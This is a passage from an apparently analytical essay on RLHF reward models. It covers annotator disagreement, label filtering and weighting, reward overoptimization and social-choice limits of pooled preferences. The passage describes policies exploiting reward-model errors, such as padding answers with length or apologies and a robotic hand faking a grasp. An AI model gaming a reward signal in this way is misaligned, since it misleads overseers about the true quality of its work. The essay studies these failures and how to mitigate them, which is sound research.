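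| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The larger model was more accurate in every comparison, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. Training on forum votes added 0.6 to 1.9 points, although forum votes alone had seemed useless for predicting Arena votes. This suggests that the model had learned something relevant from the forum votes, but that this helped only once it had also learned from people whose standards were closer to those of Arena users. A mismatch between pools of annotators explains this pattern better than a noise limit does.

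The number of labels had a less regular effect. Accuracy changed very little between 7,000 and 100,000 pairs, then rose about three points with the collection of 800,000. The three collections also differ in their prompts, answers and annotators, so the table can't show what more labels of the same kind would achieve.

Gains are nevertheless much smaller on the Arena votes than on questions with right answers. With the RLHFlow data and no forum training, the larger model was 2 points more accurate on Arena votes and 11 points more accurate on pairs of answers to exam questions from MMLU-Pro. This may be because the ceiling for individual Arena votes is much lower. Nobody can calculate that ceiling from the votes alone, because Arena normally records only one person's vote on each pair.

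If a model can predict 68.3 percent of the votes, the bounds derived earlier imply that two Arena users drawn from the same pool would disagree on at most about 43 percent of these pairs. The top of Ball's range is therefore too high for this set as a whole, though not necessarily for its most subtle pairs. These results are from 2025, so they can't show whether accuracy on human votes has since levelled off.

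The choice of test also affects where progress seems to stop. Wang and colleagues had their forum-trained models select the best of 256 answers, then scored the selected answers on two benchmarks that use a language model as judge. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to look for concise answers, scores kept improving until the reward model had seen about 10 million comparisons. On AlpacaEval, where the judge picks the best output "from a human perspective", the largest model did best after only 0.6 million. Without a correction for length, AlpacaEval scores rose and fell with answer length, and answers became shorter as training went on.

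Bias towards long answers can't explain all the flat results. Results on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed guidelines, were also flat, and correcting for style barely changed them. Those annotators may have used different criteria from the forum voters, or the model may have been close to the limit for these labels.

Some votes are mistaken. One Arena user preferred a faulty proof of a false statement about divisibility to an answer with a valid counterexample. The forum-trained model chose the answer with the counterexample. Such votes lower the ceiling, but a few examples can't show how common they are.

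A flat loss curve is also weaker evidence of a plateau on subjective tests than on objective ones, because the loss can't fall much when annotators are divided, as in the email example. Overconfidence can hide progress too, but it probably didn't here. The team's style formula also rescales the model's scores, which should correct overconfidence, and extra data still didn't help.

### Removing disputed labels

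Developers can also use the same number of labels more effectively. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) filtered the graded HelpSteer2 preferences, which come from three to five annotators for most pairs. They kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the 10 percent of pairs on which even these were far apart. They also dropped the 22 percent of pairs whose average rounded to zero. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.489 to 0.878.

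Agreement rose because the team removed the judgements and pairs that showed disagreement, not because people came to agree more. A ceiling calculated from the remaining 7,118 pairs would be too high for the original set. This filter, like those described earlier, may also have removed lasting differences in taste.

Careful data collection still seems to help. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia cite earlier tests on RewardBench's difficult chat questions. In those tests, 70-billion-parameter models trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data scored no more than 60 percent, while a model trained on the much smaller HelpSteer2 data set scored above 80 percent. The data sets differ in more than label noise, but if models trained on HH-RLHF had leveled off at 60 percent, the limit would have come from that data set.

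The WorldPM team also tried filtering with a reward model, which needs no additional annotators. They removed every forum comparison in which an existing reward model's ranking differed from the voters'. This raised the accuracy of a model trained on Quora votes from 69.0 to 85.4 percent on RewardBench and from 60.2 to 62.2 percent on Arena votes. For a model trained on StackExchange votes, the gains were only 0.5 and 0.7 points.

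When the WorldPM team trained a model only on StackExchange comparisons that the filter had removed, the model agreed with just 37 to 38 percent of Arena votes, so it had learned roughly the opposite preferences. The team concludes that apparent contradictions in forum data reflect genuine human preferences and that developers should not treat them as noise. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because votes that contradict a reward model will teach a new model the opposite preferences whether they express a minority taste or are random mistakes.

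### Giving labels different weights

A less drastic method keeps all the labels but gives some more weight than others. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) chose these weights using a small set of trusted comparisons. They trained a reward model, calculated how slightly changing each training example's weight would have changed the model's loss on the trusted set, adjusted the weights accordingly, and repeated the process. The weights therefore reflect how useful each example is for a particular purpose, and nobody has to decide which labels are wrong.

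A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained in the ordinary way on 155,577 Arena votes, reached a loss of 0.663 on held-out comparisons of answers about science, mathematics and code. Guessing gives 0.693, so the model had learned very little that helped on this test. Weighting the same votes reduced the loss to 0.557, which made the advantage over guessing more than four times as large. Much of the original error was therefore excess error.

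Part of that gain comes from matching the training data to a different standard. The science and mathematics comparisons were labelled by experts using a rubric or by automatic checks, and those labels differ from the judgements of ordinary Arena users. A second test measures the effect of noise more directly, because its trusted comparisons were also Arena votes, selected for their sophisticated prompts. Weighting reduced the loss in this test too, for every amount of training data the team tried.

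Adding labels from a poor source did not help under ordinary training. When Driss and colleagues added comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, performance under ordinary training could fall, but weighting restored it in almost all cases. Adding 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human votes did not improve on the human votes alone under ordinary training, but with weighting the combination did better than either source alone. If performance stays flat after a developer adds data, the new labels may therefore be less useful, or training may give them too much influence.

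The method takes much more compute than ordinary training, because the team has to train the model several times to find good weights. But weights learned with the small model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters. A simple rule that predicts an example's weight from its text improved them too, even when the team applied it to votes they had not used to find it. The consistency of these results across sizes makes it unlikely that larger models necessarily amplify noise.

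Driss and colleagues, some of whom work at Arena, also used their reward models to rank entire chatbots. They averaged a reward model's scores over many answers from each chatbot and compared the resulting ranking with the one from human votes. Across nine tests with chatbots held out from training, the median rank correlation was 0.83 with ordinary training and 0.95 with weights chosen for ranking chatbots. Random disagreement cancels out over many prompts, so the average preference between two chatbots can be clear even when votes on single answers are hard to predict.

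### More computation for each judgement

Developers can also use more computation for each verdict, for example by asking a judging model several times and taking the majority answer. Suppose again that 65 percent of annotators prefer the polite email, and that a judging model picks it in 70 percent of independent attempts. One verdict then matches a randomly drawn annotator 56 percent of the time. The majority of 11 verdicts picks the polite email 92 percent of the time and matches an annotator 63 percent of the time. More verdicts bring the rate of matching an annotator closer to 65 percent but never above it, so they reduce only the excess error.

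As with repeated human labels, voting strengthens systematic errors. If the judging model chose the polite email in 40 percent of attempts, a majority vote over 11 attempts would select it only 25 percent of the time.

Reasoning before a verdict could also correct an error that the model makes every time it judges without reasoning. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia tested a simple form of this in 2024 by training a 70-billion-parameter model to write a justification, in the style of their annotators, before naming the better answer. It scored 88.1 percent on RewardBench. A version that named the better answer without explanation scored 90.0 percent, and their best ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number, scored 94.1 percent.

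The written justifications were least helpful on mathematics and code, where one might expect reasoning to matter most. The model scored 84.9 percent with them and 90.9 percent without, likely because it had learned to imitate how annotators explain their choices rather than to check a proof step by step. The result is therefore weak evidence about newer judging models trained specifically to reason. RewardBench also consists largely of pairs where one answer is clearly better or correct, so even a high score would not show that reasoning helps predict the choices of annotators who disagree.

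## When more optimization makes reward errors worse

Ball is right that more compute can amplify errors if developers spend it on policy optimization. The harder they train a policy against a reward model, the more its high scores come from the reward model's mistakes. If those mistakes are random, the quality of the answers usually still rises. But quality can fall, even when the annotators all agree, if the policy finds a feature, such as length, that raises the score without improving the answer.

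### Picking the highest score also picks errors

Best-of-N is the simplest form of optimization. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually both contribute.

Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and both follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of ten draws from a standard bell curve averages about 1.54, so the highest of ten scores averages about √2 × 1.54 = 2.18. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that top score.

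| Number of answers | Average top score | True quality of the chosen answer | Error in its score | Quality if scores had no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Going from 10 answers to 1,000 more than doubles both the error in the chosen answer's score and the answer's quality. The errors reduce the possible gain by 29 percent however many answers there are.

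In general, the errors multiply the gain by 1/√(1 + v), where v is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of quality. With v = 3, half the gain remains. If more labels reduce v from 1 to 0.25, the remaining share rises from 71 to 89 percent. When labels are scarce, random disagreement reduces the gain in this way because it makes the reward model's estimates less precise.

### Rare large errors

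The result changes if a few errors are very large. Suppose a reward model scores most answers perfectly but gives one answer in a thousand, at random, 20 extra points. The chosen answer's average quality rises from 1.52 for the best of 10 to 2.27 for the best of 100, then falls to 1.37 for the best of 1,000. Among 1,000 answers, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets the bonus, and 20 points outweigh any difference in quality.

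With far more answers, quality would rise again, because many answers would have the same bonus and the best of them would win. But quality might not recover if there is always a rarer and larger error. Such errors are called heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if independent errors have much heavier tails than quality does, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields answers no better than average.

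The KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. Suppose the starting policy gives one answer a probability of one in 100 million, and the reward model mistakenly gives that answer a million points. Raising its probability to one in 10,000 adds about 100 points to the average reward but less than 0.001 to the KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of such extreme scores in the two open reward models they tested. For 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. If a model produced the best one they found 1 percent of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. A better search might find more extreme scores, and a bell curve of scores suggests but doesn't prove that the errors follow one too.

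### Errors that depend on the answer

Even moderate errors can stop the gain from further optimization if their size depends on answer quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right about answers with quality above 1 or below −1. For answers in between, it makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the reward model is unbiased in the usual sense.

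Answers that score above 1 average about 0.74 in quality, but those that score above 4 average only about 0.32, because nearly all very high scores belong to middling answers that the reward model overrated. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality falls to 0 as the required score rises. The correct limit is 1, because the best of the middling answers need the smallest error to reach a high score. The example still supports their point that unbiased errors can stop quality from growing.

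A reward model's error can do more damage when the policy can produce the feature it overrates at will. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and presents this as a cause of overoptimization. Best-of-N can only select answers the policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can teach the policy to apologise in every answer.

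### Overoptimization without disagreement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this effect systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a gold reward, as Aouad and colleagues later did. Their gold reward came from OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each reward model, using either best-of-N or PPO, and measured the gold reward of the resulting answers.

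The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward closely followed these curves:

best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the gain as the policy moves away from its starting point. With best-of-N, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

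The gold model always gives the same pair the same label, so these data contained no disagreement. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require annotators to disagree. Independent bell-curve errors can't explain the decline either. Gao and colleagues prove that with such errors, an answer's expected quality is a fixed share of its score (one half in the example above), so quality would always rise with the score.

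They attribute the decline mainly to answers that differ from the training data. If longer answers are consistently better in that data, a reward model may learn that length is always good, and the policy will keep writing longer answers after the extra words have stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the errors in these experiments depended on quality, but say OpenAI's models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they tested.

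Larger reward models had a smaller β, which made the peak higher. More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A single pass over four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it, so in this test extra computation without extra labels neither helped nor amplified errors.

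A gold reward cannot represent mistakes that all annotators share. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Every annotator could wrongly agree that it had grasped the ball.

### Adding label noise

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models and flipped 25 percent of the labels in some of their data. If each flip is independent, two such labels for the same pair disagree 37.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), which is within Ball's range.

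The noise made overoptimization worse. It caused a clear decline in the gold reward under best-of-N, which the team found difficult to observe without noise, even with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Larger reward models and more comparisons still improved the gold reward at this level of disagreement, much as they had in the original study.

Random label flips don't depend on what an answer contains, so it is not obvious why they would cause quality to fall. Noise may hide the evidence against a shortcut, such as the pairs in which the longer answer is worse. Duan and colleagues similarly attribute overoptimization to inconsistent annotations combined with neural networks' tendency to rely on easy cues. The reward models may also have memorized wrong labels, which repeated training makes easier. Coste and colleagues trained theirs for five passes over the same comparisons and did not test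 a single pass separately.

*Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) added random, normally distributed errors to the rewards during training. Small errors made little difference, and larger ones lowered performance gradually, without a collapse. We would expect this if the errors are unrelated to any feature the policy can learn to produce.

### Does RLHF scale?

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) provide some of the strongest evidence that policy optimization has diminishing returns in *Does RLHF Scale?* They trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters with reward models of similar sizes. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, training improved the smallest policy's average score on mathematics, coding and science tests by 4.4 points, but the largest policy's by only 1.9.

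Longer training also improved test scores little. The reward kept rising as the policy trained on more prompts, but most scores rose early and then levelled off. A larger reward model helped modestly. In one comparison, the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five tests before this training, 52.3 after training with a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one.

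Hou and colleagues suggest that inaccurate reward models or the optimization methods may prevent RLHF from scaling. They did not isolate the effect of annotator disagreement, since they neither measured it nor varied the amount of label noise. The levelling-off also appeared on tasks with right answers, where the reward model had learned from correctness labels. Differences in taste are an unlikely explanation there, although the same reward model was also trained on human preferences.

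Large policies might also gain less because they start with better answers and so have less to improve. Gao and colleagues used perfectly consistent labels and still found that a policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than one of 1.2 billion, with both peaking at almost the same KL divergence. Hou and colleagues got larger improvements when they used their reward models to pick the best of several answers than when they used them to train a policy. The reward models could identify better answers than the policy learned to write, so part of the shortfall must come from the training method.

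One result from Hou and colleagues does fit Ball's argument. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality in Chinese, the policy trained with the smaller reward model did better. They suspect that larger reward models overfit the noise in human preferences, but they compared only two sizes on this test and did not check the explanation. Coste and colleagues got better results with larger reward models in experiments where a quarter of the labels were known to be wrong.

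Aouad and colleagues later tested the effect of noise more directly. With a third of the labels reversed, they found steady gains from more comparisons, both with best-of-N and with a calculation that approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty. They did not train a policy, so their findings don't show whether better labels would remove the plateau that Hou and colleagues observed.

### How much of the error comes from disagreement

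None of these experiments measures how much of the reward error comes from each cause, and the shares would change with the amount of data and how far the policy moves. But Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization with no annotator disagreement, so limited data and unfamiliar answers are clearly enough to cause serious errors on their own.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) show this on a very small scale in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*. They created eight prompts and eight possible answers, with one right answer for each prompt. An ideal annotator compared the right answer with two randomly chosen wrong ones, so the data for each prompt left out the other five. Both the reward model and the policy trained on it ended up far from ideal, although every label was correct.

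Yan and colleagues report that their human annotators matched domain experts only about 70 percent of the time, and Coste and colleagues show that noise at a similar level can also make overoptimization noticeably worse. Most plausibly, random disagreement reduces the gain and makes shortcuts harder to unlearn, while shortcuts and unfamiliar answers cause most of the decline. The size of the bias annotators share remains unknown, because experiments that treat a reward model as the truth leave it out.

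### Fresh labels, ensembles and early stopping

The most direct way to handle answers unfamiliar to the reward model is to collect fresh labels for the current policy's answers, as Bai and colleagues did about once a week. If the policy now writes needlessly long answers, annotators can reject them, and the next reward model can learn from those labels.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit with their formula for reinforcement learning. If k successive reward models each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final gold reward rises by

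β × d × log k

A second reward model adds 0.69 × β × d, and a third adds only 0.41 × β × d more. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, which the team did not test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites later work in which retraining on updated feedback also slowed overoptimization, though the gains shrank with each round. New labels won't remove a bias that old and new annotators share.

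Ensembles use several reward models to detect doubtful scores. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, with different random starting points and a different order of examples. They combined the scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest score, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models. This example uses a penalty of half the variance:

| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus penalty |
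|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean ranks answer A first because one model scores it far too high, while the two cautious methods rank answer B first. In the experiments with noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization under best-of-N, but the cautious methods did not. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30 percent without noise and 75 percent with it. The improvement looks smaller when answers are compared prompt by prompt. With noisy labels and mid-sized reward models, the answers chosen using ensembles were better than those chosen using a single model on about 58 percent of prompts.

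With an ensemble, reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization completely. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as large and reduced quality considerably. Ensembles are more expensive, though, because developers have to train and run several models.

Reward model ensembles also miss errors that all their members share. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained with a single reward model wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. A policy trained with one of the cautious methods repeated itself less but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is much closer and to the south.

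Early stopping ends training before the decline begins. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect. It made the gold reward level off earlier but didn't raise the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. Early stopping limits the damage from any kind of error, including shared bias, but developers need a measure of quality other than the reward model's score to know when to stop.

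Aouad and colleagues' theory gives a rough guide to how much optimization is useful. The gain in quality is at most σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence and σ is the standard deviation of quality, and the number of comparisons sets a second limit. The two limits meet when K is close to the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which in best-of-N means choosing from about ten times as many answers. The rule has the same form with and without label noise, so the useful amount of optimization grows with the data even when annotators disagree.

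## Limits that remain when people want different things

Ball's claim is strongest where people have stable, conflicting preferences and a model must give them all the same answer. If 60 percent of users want answer A and 40 percent want answer B, a single answer satisfies at most 60 percent of them, however much data or computation goes into choosing it. A model that randomly gave A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time would do worse, satisfying 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of users on average.

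The limit disappears if the model's input identifies the user, because the model can then give each user the answer that user wants. This works only if users differ in stable ways, which developers can check by asking the same person the same question twice.

The same method for bounding the accuracy ceiling works with how often people agree with their own earlier choices. In the earlier example, annotators disagreed with each other 30 percent of the time and with themselves 20 percent of the time. The ceiling is between 70 and 82 percent for a model that doesn't know who the annotator is, and between 80 and 89 percent for one that does.

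The 60 percent limit also assumes that only a user's first choice will satisfy them. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged each of three answers to a prompt separately, as acceptable or not. On 79 percent of the 107 prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three people who judged them. The paper illustrates this with the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

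The 79 percent figure is weak evidence of a hidden consensus. Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and random acceptances at that rate would produce a similar result on about 80 percent of prompts. The study does show that people often accept more than one answer. The most widely accepted answer to each prompt satisfied 89 percent of its judges, although picking it by those same votes inflates the figure. A forced choice between two answers doesn't record whether someone would accept both, so a 60–40 split can overstate how many users a single answer would disappoint.

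### Counting votes or weighing preferences

Even with only two answers, the better one for a divided group depends on how people's preferences are combined. Suppose utility measures how much a person values an answer, on the same scale as the Bradley–Terry reward. If 51 percent of users prefer A by 0.1 and 49 percent prefer B by 3, A wins a majority vote, but B has the higher average utility.

If all users consistently choose the answer they prefer, A wins by 51 to 49. If they choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, those who slightly prefer A pick it only 52.5 percent of the time, while those who prefer B still pick A 4.7 percent of the time. The share of votes for A is then

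0.51 × 0.525 + 0.49 × 0.047 = 0.29

A model trained on the pooled votes therefore picks B, which also has the higher average utility, by 0.49 × 3 − 0.51 × 0.1 = 1.42. The users and their preferences are the same in both cases, and only the consistency of their choices differs. Inconsistency helps here because it gives information about how strong a preference is.

That information is mostly lost when preferences are very strong. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A by 2 and 30 percent prefer B by 10. A gets 62 percent of the votes under the Bradley–Terry model, although B's average utility is higher by 1.6. People with a gap of 5 already choose their preferred answer 99 percent of the time, so widening the gap to 10 adds almost nothing to their influence.

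*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

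Average utility is itself a debatable goal because it assumes that a utility gap of 3 means the same for everyone, which votes can't confirm. Under Bradley–Terry, a decisive person has more influence than a hesitant one, even if both care equally about the answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving great weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How pooled training ranks three or more answers

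With more than two answers, pooled training ranks them by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each answer wins against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this assuming unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often and a reward model that can give each answer any reward.

This happens because reward-model training raises an answer's reward when the answer wins a comparison and lowers it when the answer loses. For each answer, these effects cancel when the average win rate the model predicts equals the actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards end up in the same order as the actual win rates.

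Suppose annotators compare three emails about the delayed assignment. Sixty percent rank the long polite email first, the short polite one second and the blunt one last. The other 40 percent rank the short polite email first, the blunt one second and the long one last.

| Email | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Long polite | 60% against short polite, 60% against blunt | 60% |
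| Short polite | 40% against long polite, 100% against blunt | 70% |
| Blunt | 40% against long polite, 0% against short polite | 20% |

Pooled training gives the short polite email the highest reward, although a majority prefers the long one to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head. The result is still arguably a good compromise here, because everyone ranks the short polite email first or second.

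Another problem is that the result depends on the blunt email, which no one ranks first. Without it, the long email would have won by 60 to 40. Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent who prefer the long email falsely ranked the blunt email above the short polite one, the short polite email's Borda count would fall to 40 percent and the long email would win.

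*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO depends on the data in the same way. In one example, two equally large groups prefer different answers, and a third answer makes up 2 percent of those sampled for comparison. Raising its share to 4 percent reverses DPO's ranking of the first two answers, even with unlimited data, although the correct ranking by average reward stays the same.

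They also describe how DPO can promote mediocre answers. In their example, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The average reward is 1.33 for both long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones, but DPO ranks medium first.

The margins in both examples are tiny. A medium summary wins 50.3 percent of its comparisons with a long or short one, a reward difference of about 0.013. If the reference model wrote all three lengths equally often, then even with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1), the trained policy would write a medium summary only about 1.14 times as often as a long one. The loss would become large only if developers optimized the policy much harder.

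Shirali and colleagues also found that the two rankings disagreed on real opinions. In a Pew Research Center survey, 5,101 people rated how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing one of four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The Borda count ranked the third option highest, although Republicans, Democrats and everyone else each ranked it only second or third, while the average reward ranked "not at all likely" highest. Moderately changing how often the options were compared also changed the Borda winner. However, the respondents were describing their own plans, and the team selected this question as an example, so the result doesn't show how often such reversals occur in preference data.

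### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

A better training formula can't always recover the answer with the highest average utility, because the votes may not contain enough information. In the 51–49 example with consistent choices, swapping the two utility gaps would make A the better answer by a wide margin without changing any votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. But they also prove that if differences between people act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer, the Borda ranking usually matches the ranking by average utility.

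Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility can be lost when each user chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. They measure the loss by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by that of the trained policy, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the policy could deliver as little as half of what was possible. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers answer x to answer y with probability

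σ(b × (utility of x − utility of y))

where b describes how reliably choices follow utilities. If a user picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1 percent of the time, b is about 4.6.

The central problem is that even unlimited votes can fail to show which answer has the highest average utility. In an example with b = 4.6, 18.7 percent of users value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 81.3 percent value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group picks X 99 percent of the time and the second picks it 39 percent of the time, so X wins half of its comparisons. All other pairs also split evenly. Every pair is therefore tied, although X's average utility is 0.187, more than twice the 0.081 of any other answer.

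Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that if each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

when there are many possible answers. For b = 4.6, this is 2.34. For a policy without a KL limit, they prove that the distortion of RLHF and DPO is higher than this value but at most its square, which is 5.5.

The proof of the upper limit bounds the S-shaped choice curve with straight lines above and below it. The curve is steepest for small differences in utility and flattens for large ones, and the formula above is its steepest slope divided by its average slope from 0 to b. The argument for RLHF applies this factor twice, once when it compares the chosen answer with the average answer in the data and again when it compares that average with the best answer.

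A KL limit can make the loss much larger. Suppose that 95 percent of users value answer A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while 5 percent value only B. Nearly all comparisons in the data involve C. Against C, B wins 5.9 percent of the time and A wins 5.1 percent, so the reward model ranks B above A. If the starting policy almost never writes C and the KL limit keeps C rare, training will favour B over A. Yet users prefer A to B about 70 percent of the time, and A's average utility is four times as high.

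In such cases the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with b, and it has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently. The example depends on compared answers that differ greatly from the starting policy's own. When the compared answers match the policy's, Gölz and colleagues know of no exponential loss, though they have not ruled one out. Collecting fresh comparisons of the policy's own answers, as Bai and colleagues did, should make this failure less likely.

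An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the best possible guarantee of 2.34, with or without a KL limit. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other permitted policy. In the email example, it would choose the long polite email, which beats both alternatives. All these figures are worst cases for a single prompt with unlimited data, so they don't estimate how much users lose in practice.

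Even a little information about annotators can help. Suppose each annotator in the example with answer X compares it with two other answers. If each annotator's two choices are independent, they pick X both times in about 31 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent if every annotator were indifferent. The difference reveals a group that strongly favours X, which single votes could not show, however many were collected. The lower limit on distortion therefore need not apply to every method when users provide two or more comparisons.

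Shirali and colleagues use the same kind of information to improve DPO. When each comparison comes with another by the same annotator, they can approximately correct DPO's objective towards the average reward. If every type of user labels each pair, there is a loss that leads to the ideal policy given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss that trains the policy directly can use the other pairs and still guarantee finding the ideal policy. To use all the data, developers would have to train separate reward models, which takes more compute and storage.

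### Preferences that form a cycle

Sometimes no set of rewards can reproduce the annotators' combined preferences. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model can't score A above B, B above C, and C above A at once.

Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, and each pair is compared equally often. A model that looks at both answers together could predict a person's choice 66.7 percent of the time. A reward model that scores each answer separately can reach at most 55.6 percent, because its scores can't form a cycle and so must contradict at least one of the three majorities. Unlimited data would not close this gap, which comes from the cycle rather than from the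 44 percent rate at which two annotators disagree. If two thirds preferred A to C instead, that rate would be the same, but a reward model could match the majority on every pair.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide a reward model's excess error into two parts. One part arises when the model's internal representation can't distinguish answers that people judge differently. The other arises when the preferences it can distinguish don't fit any single set of rewards. In the example above, a representation that treats A and C as identical predicts an even split between them and misses the two-thirds majority for C. A representation that separates all three answers removes this error but leaves the second kind, because no single set of rewards fits the cycle.

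They conclude that a richer representation can increase the total error. In tests on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the first part of the error fell and the second rose as the representation became more detailed. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

A cycle in the preferences sets a minimum total error for a one-score reward model. A richer representation can't raise that minimum on the same comparisons if it keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, because it can always reproduce the coarser model's rewards. The rise in error in some tests presumably comes from how the team fitted the rewards.

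### Experiments with hidden information and personal models

Developers can first test whether something missing from pooled data influenced the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Their method predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the text of the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the two combined.

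They also tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Training | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, cautious choice | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Separating the labels by question raised accuracy on helpfulness by 4.4 points, even though the separate model trained on only about half the data. The cautious method doesn't need to know which question an annotator answered. It judges each response by the low end of its predicted range of scores, which penalizes responses that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. Without this caution, the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1 percent of the time, so predicting a range of scores was not enough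 by itself.

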